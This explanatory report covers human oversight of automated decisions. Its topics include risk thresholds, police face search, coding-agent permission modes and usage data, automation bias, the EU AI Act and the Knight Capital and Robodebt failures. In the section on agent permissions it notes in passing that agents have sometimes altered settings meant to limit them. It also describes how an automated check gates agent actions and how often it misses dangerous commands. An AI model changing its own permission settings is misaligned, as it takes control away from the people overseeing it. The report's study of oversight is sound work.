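The best place for the line depends on how common fraud is and how bad each kind of mistake is. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the standard formula, which looks like this for the benefits office:

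β = (honest claims ÷ fraudulent claims) × (cost of a wrongful flag ÷ cost of a missed fraud)

The office gets the best average result if it flags a claim whenever its score is more than β times as likely for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one. This rule doesn't require bell curves. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are a distance d apart, the rule corresponds to this threshold, measured from the centre of the honest claims:

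threshold = d/2 + (ln β)/d

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With d = 2, the threshold is 1 + (ln β)/2.

Suppose the office considers the two mistakes equally bad. There are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so β is 99 and the best threshold is about 3.3. The agent would then catch about ten frauds and wrongly flag about five families. If a wrongful flag is ten times as bad as a missed fraud, the best threshold rises to about 4.4, and the agent would probably catch one fraud at most. With that weighting, the agent isn't accurate enough to suspend payments at any useful threshold.

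The same agent could still be good enough to decide which families get a letter asking for a payslip, so the office could set a low threshold for letters and a much higher one for suspensions.

Among the manager's new households, one claim in a hundred is fraudulent instead of one in ten. If the curves and costs stay the same, the formula puts the best threshold for these households about 1.2 standard deviations higher.

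### A moral choice that looks technical

Analysts can also use the formula in reverse, to find how bad a missed fraud must be, relative to a wrongful flag, for a given threshold to be best. In this example, a threshold of 3 is best if one missed fraud is as bad as 1.8 wrongful flags, a threshold of 2 if it is as bad as 13, and a threshold of 1 if it is as bad as 99. An analyst can type "1" into a settings page without realising that he has judged stopping one cheat to be worth wrongly flagging 99 families, which few officials would say in public.

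The analyst's training helps him estimate the curves and the amount of fraud, but it gives him no special authority to decide how bad it is for a family to miss its rent. The director or the city's elected council could decide how to weigh the two mistakes, and the analyst could then calculate the threshold.

Douer and Meyer note that the values behind a threshold may come from the system's designers, its operators or the organisation that deploys it, and that these groups may disagree. They calculated how much a perfectly rational operator would contribute to the decisions of a weapon that recommends targets. In one case, the machine was three times as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. If the operator and the designers weighed mistakes the same way, the operator contributed less than 10%. If their decision criteria differed by more than a factor of ten, the contribution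 rose to 40–50%, because the operator had good reason to rely less on the machine's advice. A caseworker who thinks wrongful suspensions are far worse than the threshold implies would likewise have reason to second-guess even an accurate agent.

Some people will object to the formula itself, because it lets enough recovered money outweigh any harm to a family. Someone who believes families have a right not to lose their income because of a score alone would want a limit that no calculation can override, such as a requirement for written evidence.

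### The police face-search threshold

British police chiefs have made such a choice. Officers use a face-search system to compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photos. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under.

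The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

The fall from 56% to 14% is a poor measure of how many useful leads the police lost, because many of the missing matches may have been wrong. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in official tests, at the low threshold police used, the software returned the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person was in the database. But it can also return innocent people, and at some settings wrong matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. If two groups have different score curves,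 the same threshold can expose them to very different risks.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, says trained officers review the results before taking any action. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the number of people police questioned after a wrong match is unknown. The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold is in use, so outsiders cannot judge the choice.

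The ministry has since bought a different algorithm. According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v5.5*, police can use it at settings where its performance does not vary significantly between demographic groups. If this holds up in operation, police may face less of a trade-off between leads and fairness. In the month when they had to choose between the two, the council changed a numerical setting and so decided how many innocent people could come under suspicion for the sake of a lead.

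### How often people change defaults

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides some evidence on whether people keep the settings they are given. By default, it asked for approval before every file write and command. When Anthropic introduced a more automatic option in March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the existing default as "purposefully conservative".

Many users did not keep this default as it was. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026:

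- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything;
- 62% had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands;
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

These figures probably overstate how often people change defaults in general. This default interrupted programmers dozens or even hundreds of times a day, and they could stop the interruptions from the prompt. A risk threshold on a settings page doesn't interrupt anyone, so the analyst at the benefits office could leave it alone for years. Programmers are also more used to changing settings than most office workers.

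In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on most of its plans in "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most requests for approval. People who had never chosen a mode moved to it automatically and saw a notice. People who had chosen a different default might see one prompt asking whether to switch, which they could decline. The share of people who switch back to manual approval would be better evidence of how strongly defaults influence behaviour, because auto mode doesn't constantly give people a reason to leave it.

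The person using an AI system may not be the one who chooses its permissions. According to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's product documentation, an organisation's administrators can set a starting mode that overrides an employee's own setting, or turn auto mode off for everyone. Organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, so Anthropic's default is stricter where mistakes may be more serious.

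### What agents may do without asking

Claude Code's main permission modes differ in how much the agent can do before a person has to respond:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Little beyond reading; it asks before most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edit files in the working folder and run common file commands, including delete |
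| Plan | Explore and propose a plan, but normally make no edits until the user approves it |
| Auto | Act after a second AI model has reviewed the action and found it acceptable |
| Bypass | Almost anything, apart from actions that a rule forbids and a few built-in exceptions |

These modes mostly determine when the agent must ask. A separate limit, a sandbox, restricts what the agent can reach once it acts. *Codex — full documentation* describes both for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex has no network access, and on a user's own computer the operating system typically confines it to the current project. An approval policy determines when it must ask. The sandbox still works when a user approves something by mistake.

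Developers now apply similar permissions to agents that operate other software. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps as well. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can ask for approval before it uses a connected app in a way that has side effects. It always asks if the app's developer has labelled the action as destructive, so this safeguard depends on accurate labels. If the benefits agent worked this way, the engineer who connected it to the payment system would have to label "suspend payment" as destructive, even though it deletes nothing.

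Agents have sometimes altered settings meant to limit them, so permissions are safest where the agent cannot change them.

### How people use these permissions

The most complete usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers a period when manual approval was still the default. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 did so in over 40%.

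Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention.

That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of good supervision. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither has much to do with preventing harm. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

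Supervision was also less common on harder tasks. Agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models had some human involvement in 87% of their actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of all these actions appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself classified the actions, and it could not detect any human checks outside the recorded data.

Later figures show that Claude Code users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve individual actions out of habit. But most requests are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure how carefully they read the requests or the plans.

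Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were real work, but users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have had different habits or tasks. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

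Auto mode still depends on thresholds that people chose. Its automated check sorts actions into acceptable and risky ones, and it can block a safe action or allow a dangerous one. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to manual approval. In Anthropic's own trial, the check stopped 89% of dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a software developer's response to the change, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

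### Responsibility for a default

Suppose the benefits agent came with a threshold of 1 and the analyst left it unchanged. An innocent family would lose its income, just as if he had typed the number himself. The analyst could say that he never chose the threshold, and the seller could say that the analyst was free to change it.

A developer chooses one default setting for every customer, knowing that some will keep it. It can test the default before release and, in many products, collect data on what happens afterwards. It also decides how easy the setting is to find. These are reasons to hold the developer responsible for the foreseeable results of leaving the default unchanged.

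A cautious default doesn't end the developer's responsibility, because the developer can foresee that most people will find a way to silence a product that asks for approval too often. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because tiring approval requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Blaming the user is reasonable when one careless person switches off a safeguard, but it is a poor excuse when 62% of users have loosened it.

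The best threshold depends partly on facts and priorities specific to the city. The seller can estimate how well the scores separate fraud from honesty, but it doesn't know how common fraud is in this city, and it has no right to decide how much the city should care about wrongful suspensions. No single default can suit cities with very different rates of fraud. An analyst who understands this and keeps the default anyway has made a choice, and is responsible for it in much the same way as if he had entered the number.

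That argument assumes the analyst can make a sensible choice. Meyer and Sheridan, in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, argue that control over a setting benefits users only if they have the relevant information and can adjust the setting correctly. Even informed users may struggle, as Lynn and colleagues cite experiments in which participants did not easily adapt their decisions to the rewards and penalties they faced. A seller that offers an adjustable threshold but no data on its effects has not given the analyst the means to set it well, and therefore keeps much of the responsibility.

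The seller could instead ship the agent without a default threshold and require the city to choose one before the agent can run. During installation, the software could use past claims that the office had checked by hand to estimate how many frauds the agent would catch and how many innocent families it would flag at several thresholds. A hurried analyst might still pick the first threshold listed, but he couldn't claim afterward that he didn't know the likely number of wrongful flags.

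The developer often knows more about which permissions are safe, because it can see which actions go wrong across many customers. The user knows what the agent can reach and how much harm a mistake there could do. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but auto mode doesn't force them to. As with Tesla's manual, such advice gives a careless user less of an excuse, but the developer still has a duty to prevent obvious and serious harm. An employee whose administrator has fixed the mode has the strongest excuse, because she couldn't choose it.

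The city can also set permissions according to the harm each action could do. Claude Code, for example, lets an organisation write rules that require Claude to ask for approval even in auto mode. With similar rules, the benefits agent could restore a family's payments without asking anyone, but would need a caseworker's approval to stop them.

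## Approving and overriding the system's decisions

A caseworker who must approve each suspension can save a family's income with one click, but only if she recognises the agent's mistake.

### Approving and interrupting

A person is "in the loop" if the system must wait for her approval, and "on the loop" if it goes ahead unless she interrupts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes people "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall performance, as the director does.

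Approval and interruption differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose the agent flags 100 families a day and the caseworker can review only 20. If the agent needs her approval, the other 80 families keep their payments while they wait. If she can only interrupt, the agent suspends those 80 families' payments without anyone having reviewed them. Approval is safer here because a delay costs the city a little money, while a family whose payments are wrongly suspended may lose its home. For a system that shoots down incoming missiles, waiting for approval could be more dangerous than acting without it.

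Approval protects families much less if the caseworker has to clear all 100 flags by evening.

### The operator's share of the outcome

Douer and Meyer propose a measure of how much an operator adds to a system's decisions:

operator's share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final outcome, here whether a family's payment stops, and Y is the agent's output, a flag or a clearance. H is entropy, which measures how hard something is to guess. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone sees the agent's output, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio H(Z|Y)/H(Z) is therefore the share of the outcome's variation that the agent's output does not explain. In the model, that share can come only from the operator.

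Suppose the caseworker sees equal numbers of flagged and cleared claims, and can stop or continue the payment on any of them. She disagrees with flags as often as with clearances, so half of all payments stop and H(Z) is 1. If she agrees with the agent 95% of the time, her share is:

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29

| What the caseworker does | Her share |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the agent 95% of the time | 0.29 |
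| Agrees 99% of the time | 0.08 |
| Tosses a coin for each claim | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of what the agent recommends | 0 |

The coin has the maximum score because noise counts as contribution under this measure. Good and bad disagreements also count equally. If the agent makes a mistake in 1% of claims, a caseworker who corrects every mistake scores 0.08, the same as one who never reads the file and clicks the wrong button once in 100 claims.

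The measure is an average, so a rare but vital intervention barely changes it. A caseworker who disagreed with the agent once in 10,000 claims would score about 0.001, even if that one decision saved a family's home.

The measure also treats earlier choices as fixed. When the caseworker's share is 0.08, the remaining 0.92 reflects the agent's output, which depends on the director's objective, the analyst's threshold and the seller's training data. Changing any of these could alter the result for thousands of families without changing her score. The measure can suggest that her approval adds little, but it does not show who is responsible for the rest.

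The model also doesn't account for the operator's time. Douer and Meyer find that an operator who must approve decisions and one who may only interrupt them can have the same share of responsibility, because both see the same information and make the final decision. This holds only if the operator has time to consider every case, which the caseworker with 100 flags a day does not.

### What the model predicts

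In Douer and Meyer's example of a weapon that recommends targets, a rational operator who weighs mistakes the same way as the designers has a share that depends mainly on how well she and the machine can tell targets from other objects:

- If the machine is more than twice as good as she is, her share is below 20%.
- If they are equally good, her share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor.
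- If the machine is less than a third as good as she is, she determines almost everything.

One paper concludes that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because a person may have an important formal role but almost no effect on the outcome.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on students. In the first experiment, 60 participants acted as factory inspectors. Each judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed the system's classification. Half the participants had an easy version and half a hard one. Everyone used an accurate system, which classified 87% of items correctly, and a weaker one, which classified 69% correctly.

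| Participants' own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model's predictions were far off in one case. Participants with low ability should have relied almost entirely on the accurate system, but they overestimated themselves and kept overruling it. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Their large share of the outcome included a large share of the mistakes, so a city should not aim to raise its caseworkers' scores on this measure.

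A second experiment, with 30 students of low ability, produced the same result. It also included an equally capable system whose designers had worried far more about missing a defect, so it raised many false alarms. The predicted share rose from 12% to 73%, and the measured share from 43% to 85%.

### Feeling responsible

After each part, the students rated how much they had contributed. Their average ratings closely followed their measured shares, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six combinations of participant and system. But their opinion of the system's quality influenced these ratings most. A caseworker who wrongly believes that her agent is excellent may therefore feel that little depends on her.

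Other people can judge an operator's contribution very differently. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli cheese factory where an alert signals to an operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Checking a tank takes 15 minutes and costs more, on average, than the occasional ruined batch, so a rational operator always obeys the alert, and his calculated share of the responsibility is zero.

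The researchers then described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and flushed detergent into a tank holding about 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought his colleague had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers gave similar ratings. There was only one person in each role, so these responses only illustrate how opinions can differ.

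The managers also said, reasonably, that the operator should have consulted the supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier. The calculation leaves out a quick phone call because the model allows only two responses, flushing the tank or climbing up to inspect it. A zero share means that the operator chose the best option in the model, which may not have been the best option he had.

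An interface can also remove the operator's options. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions, and a support system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. Those with one action could only accept the recommendation or ignore it.

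The group with one option felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups, and felt they had known less and caused less. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference. The group with one option also decided faster and more accurately, because the support system never removed the correct action in the first nine rounds.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as people still have a meaningful choice. But participants with more options chose wrongly more often, so they had caused more crashes by the time they answered the questions. This alone could have made them feel more responsible.

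The last round separates feeling responsible from being able to prevent harm, because every action available to participants led to a crash, whether they had one button or six. A caseworker whose screen offers "approve", "approve with note" and "refer to supervisor" may likewise feel that she is making decisions, even if the supervisor approves everything.

### Automation bias

People who work with automated systems tend to rely on them too much and discount evidence that contradicts them. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a caseworker approves a mistaken flag.

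A reviewer who agrees with a system's wrong advice is not necessarily biased toward it, since she might have made the same mistake unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a stricter measure, which counts how often wrong advice leads people to change a judgment they had already got right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the benefits office asks for a written reason only when a caseworker rejects a flag, accepting a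 wrong flag takes less work than rejecting it.

AI agents add a further difficulty because they hand over finished work that looks plausible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the defects that failed the checks, but often missed the silent ones while feeling very confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had such evidence but misread it.

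A wrongful suspension looks like any other flag on the caseworker's screen. The error becomes visible only when the family complains, after their payments have stopped.

Showing the reviewer more of the agent's work helps only partly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people missed small but important errors when they had to read a long display of the agent's steps. Designs that focused on the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to trust a wrong result.

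Training may reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. The study cannot show that training was the reason, since people who choose a military career may differ in other ways, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

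People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Overriding more often therefore does not necessarily make someone a better reviewer. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

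### Whether review improves decisions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes three increasingly demanding aims for oversight. The first is for a person to take over when the system hands her control. The second is for her to detect the system's errors and decide whether to override it. The third is for her and the system to do better together than either would alone.

The best evidence that people can reach the third aim comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 cases, the team could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk that the child would be taken into foster care within two years. The teams did not have to look at the score or follow it.

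Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the tool, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The teams investigated more of the children at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, but they did not simply follow the tool's score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

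The trial varied access to the tool, so it directly shows that the algorithm helped the social workers. It is harder to establish whether the social workers also improved on the algorithm, because letting it decide alone was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have done alone and concluded that the teams probably protected children better and treated groups more fairly.

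In recruitment, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared how fairly different ways of searching for candidates treated men and women. The algorithm's lists scored at most 0.699 on the paper's fairness measure. Recruiters' choices from those lists scored 0.791, and their manual searches scored 0.813. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for themselves produced the fairest sets. The scores do not measure whether the recruiters found better candidates.

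Findings from courts are more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges often override algorithms and that the evidence on the results is weak. In one study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out what mattered in information the algorithm did not have.

Extra information also helps explain the success in child protection, where the social workers knew things the algorithm did not. They discussed each case as a team and had to reach their own decision. The caseworker in the benefits office works alone, sees a suspension the agent has already prepared, and may have only its score to go on. She could do much better with the family's documents and a colleague to consult.

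### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively only if she meets four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | How the caseworker could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system's behaviour or its effects | The office suspends the payment whatever she clicks |
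| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and about how to reduce it | She sees a score without the family's documents |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | Exhaustion or monotony makes her attention drift |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due weight | Her bonus depends on money recovered |

The first three conditions are also Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility, so in their account an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The AutoPractices Project's definition of human agency has no equivalent to fitting intentions, but they matter in a benefits office that has given its staff a reason to ignore problems.

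Causal power differs from the share that Douer and Meyer calculate. A caseworker who reads every file, finds every flag justified and approves them all has a share of zero, even though she had the power to refuse any of them. Her low share would be a warning sign only if some of the flags had been wrong.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the task. A caseworker who approved a suspension without opening the file is to blame for the result if she had the documents, 20 minutes and the authority to refuse. If she had only 30 seconds, much of the blame belongs to whoever set her workload.

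Employers control many of the things that help or hinder an overseer. Sterz and colleagues suggest training overseers on examples of the system's errors and letting them form their own view of a case before they see the system's output. They also warn that accountability can backfire. Staff who must file a report whenever they override the system may go along with decisions they believe are wrong. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of overseers, treats a badly designed job as a failure of oversight in itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers can make good intentions more likely by making the work satisfying, though they cannot prevent bad ones.

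### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to systems for benefits decisions from December 2027, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must build suitable measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

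- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Understanding and interpreting the output come under epistemic access, and overriding and interrupting come under causal power. Article 14 covers the other two conditions less fully. It calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness will not keep a tired person alert. It also sets no minimum time for each case. A provider who supplies clear explanations and a working "reject" button cannot stop a city from giving its caseworkers 100 flags a day.

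For some systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This should catch more errors, unless both people start from the system's answer and make the same mistake.

### Green's criticism

Rules like these may do harm, according to Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human input. His argument runs as follows:

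1. Most research suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, even when they may override it and have an explanation of its output.
2. A requirement for human oversight therefore does not reliably prevent harm.
3. The requirement still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have had to defend.
4. When something goes wrong, agency leaders and sellers can blame the employee who approved the decision.

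Green illustrates the last step with the case of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition system falsely matched him. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserved some criticism, but they had not chosen to use such a tool. Holding the nearest employee responsible for that choice makes them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for something they had little control over.

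The child-protection trial is the strongest evidence against the first step. It involved hundreds of professionals working on real cases in a public agency, and it measured harm to children instead of agreement with a score. It suggests that people can work well with an algorithm when they have their own information and time to discuss it. Green himself mentions an earlier study of a similar tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

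But one success does not show that oversight works wherever a law requires it, and the studies of silent defects and extra effort suggest that it does not. Most employees who approve an algorithm's decisions have neither a team nor a daily meeting to discuss them. The reply also does not refute Green's third and fourth steps. Even a perfect reviewer can only correct decisions that depart from the system's purpose. If the purpose itself is unjust, good review makes the system run more smoothly and makes it harder to argue against.

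Green wants to keep people involved in these decisions. He proposes that an agency should first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using the algorithm. This moves the burden from the caseworker to the director. The trial by Grimon and Mills is the kind of evidence he asks for, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

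A city too small to run a trial with thousands of families can still test its reviewers cheaply. It could add old claims with known correct answers to the caseworkers' queue, including 20 that the agent had wrongly flagged, and ensure that these test cases affect no payments. If the caseworkers catch 12 of the 20, the office can expect them to miss about 40% of wrongful flags. With 50 wrongful flags a month, about 20 innocent families would still lose their income. A director who knows this figure and keeps the agent running can no longer cite the caseworker's signature as the families' protection.

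## Stopping and retiring a system

Once the office knows that its caseworkers miss many wrongful flags, someone has to decide whether the agent should keep running. "Stopping" it could mean four different things:

| Act | Effect | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting | Blocks one action | A caseworker rejects a suspension |
| Pausing | Halts the whole system for a time | The head of service withdraws the agent's access to the payment system |
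| Undoing | Reverses what the system has done | Staff restore payments and send families the money they missed |
| Retiring | Ends the system's use for good | The office removes the agent and gives its work to people or another program |

Rejecting one suspension protects only one family. Pausing the agent protects future families, but those it has already cut off stay without income until someone restores their payments. Even then, the office cannot give back a home that a family lost in the meantime.

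### How harm builds up before a stop

If a system does harm at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the total before a pause:

harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the agent wrongly suspends ten families a day. The office takes 30 days to notice from the appeals, 14 days to decide on a pause and one day to carry it out, so 450 families lose their income. An off switch that worked in a minute would spare only ten of them. If a weekly check of a random sample cut the time to notice to seven days, it would spare 230.

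The formula gives the number of families affected, but each family's loss also grows while it waits. If nobody restores any payments during those 45 days, the families lose a combined total of about 10,000 days of income. Halving the delay would cut that total by about three-quarters, because fewer families would lose their payments and each would wait less time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

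On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital made a trading error that cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's stock markets, describes the error in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when the market opened, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Because of a change Knight had made in 2005, Power Peg no longer stopped when an order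 was complete. In 45 minutes, the router made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 orders.

The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. The rate is rough because the final loss also depended on price changes in the shares Knight had accumulated.

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so most of the delay came after they noticed a problem. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits on each account, and they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million, even if nobody yet understood the fault.

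Knight's staff could also have noticed the problem earlier. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, Knight's system sent them 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The team tried to undo the software change by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. If the team had paused the router first, a failed repair would have cost much less.

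An automatic pause could have acted faster than any person. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop new orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, so at the average rate they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

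The benefits office could set a similar cap. If the agent tried to suspend payments to more than 30 families in a day, it would lose access to the payment system until the head of service restored it. The cap might sometimes interrupt justified suspensions, but that would harm the city far less than a runaway agent could harm its residents.

### Robodebt

Knight's staff had minutes to decide. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, ministers and officials had years.

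The government used Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme relied on a fixed calculation called income averaging, which spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Suppose a student earns $26,000 in six months of work and truthfully claims benefits for the other six. Averaging assigns her $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden $13,000 in income while on benefits.

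Counts of the people affected differ, partly because they measure different things. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, refers to more than 500,000 victims.

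A royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the commission found the scheme was known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law. Victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts kept raising concerns for almost five years, according to the government statement. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

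Ministers had the clearest power to end the scheme sooner. According to the Goulburn Post, the commission accused one minister, Alan Tudge, of using the media to discourage criticism, and said another, Christian Porter, should at least have directed his department to produce documents for him. Renee Leon, a former head of the Department of Human Services, told the commission that a third minister, Stuart Robert, initially dismissed her calls to end the scheme. Robert says he worked hard to get legal advice and close it down. The Goulburn Post reports that the commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, another former head of the department, fell short in her obligations.

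Other people could stop only part of the scheme or advise someone else to act. A tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but the next person still had to bring their own case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise important legal questions. It also recommended that agencies either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, since officials can more easily ignore draft advice. It proposed that departments should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman investigate complaints about government.

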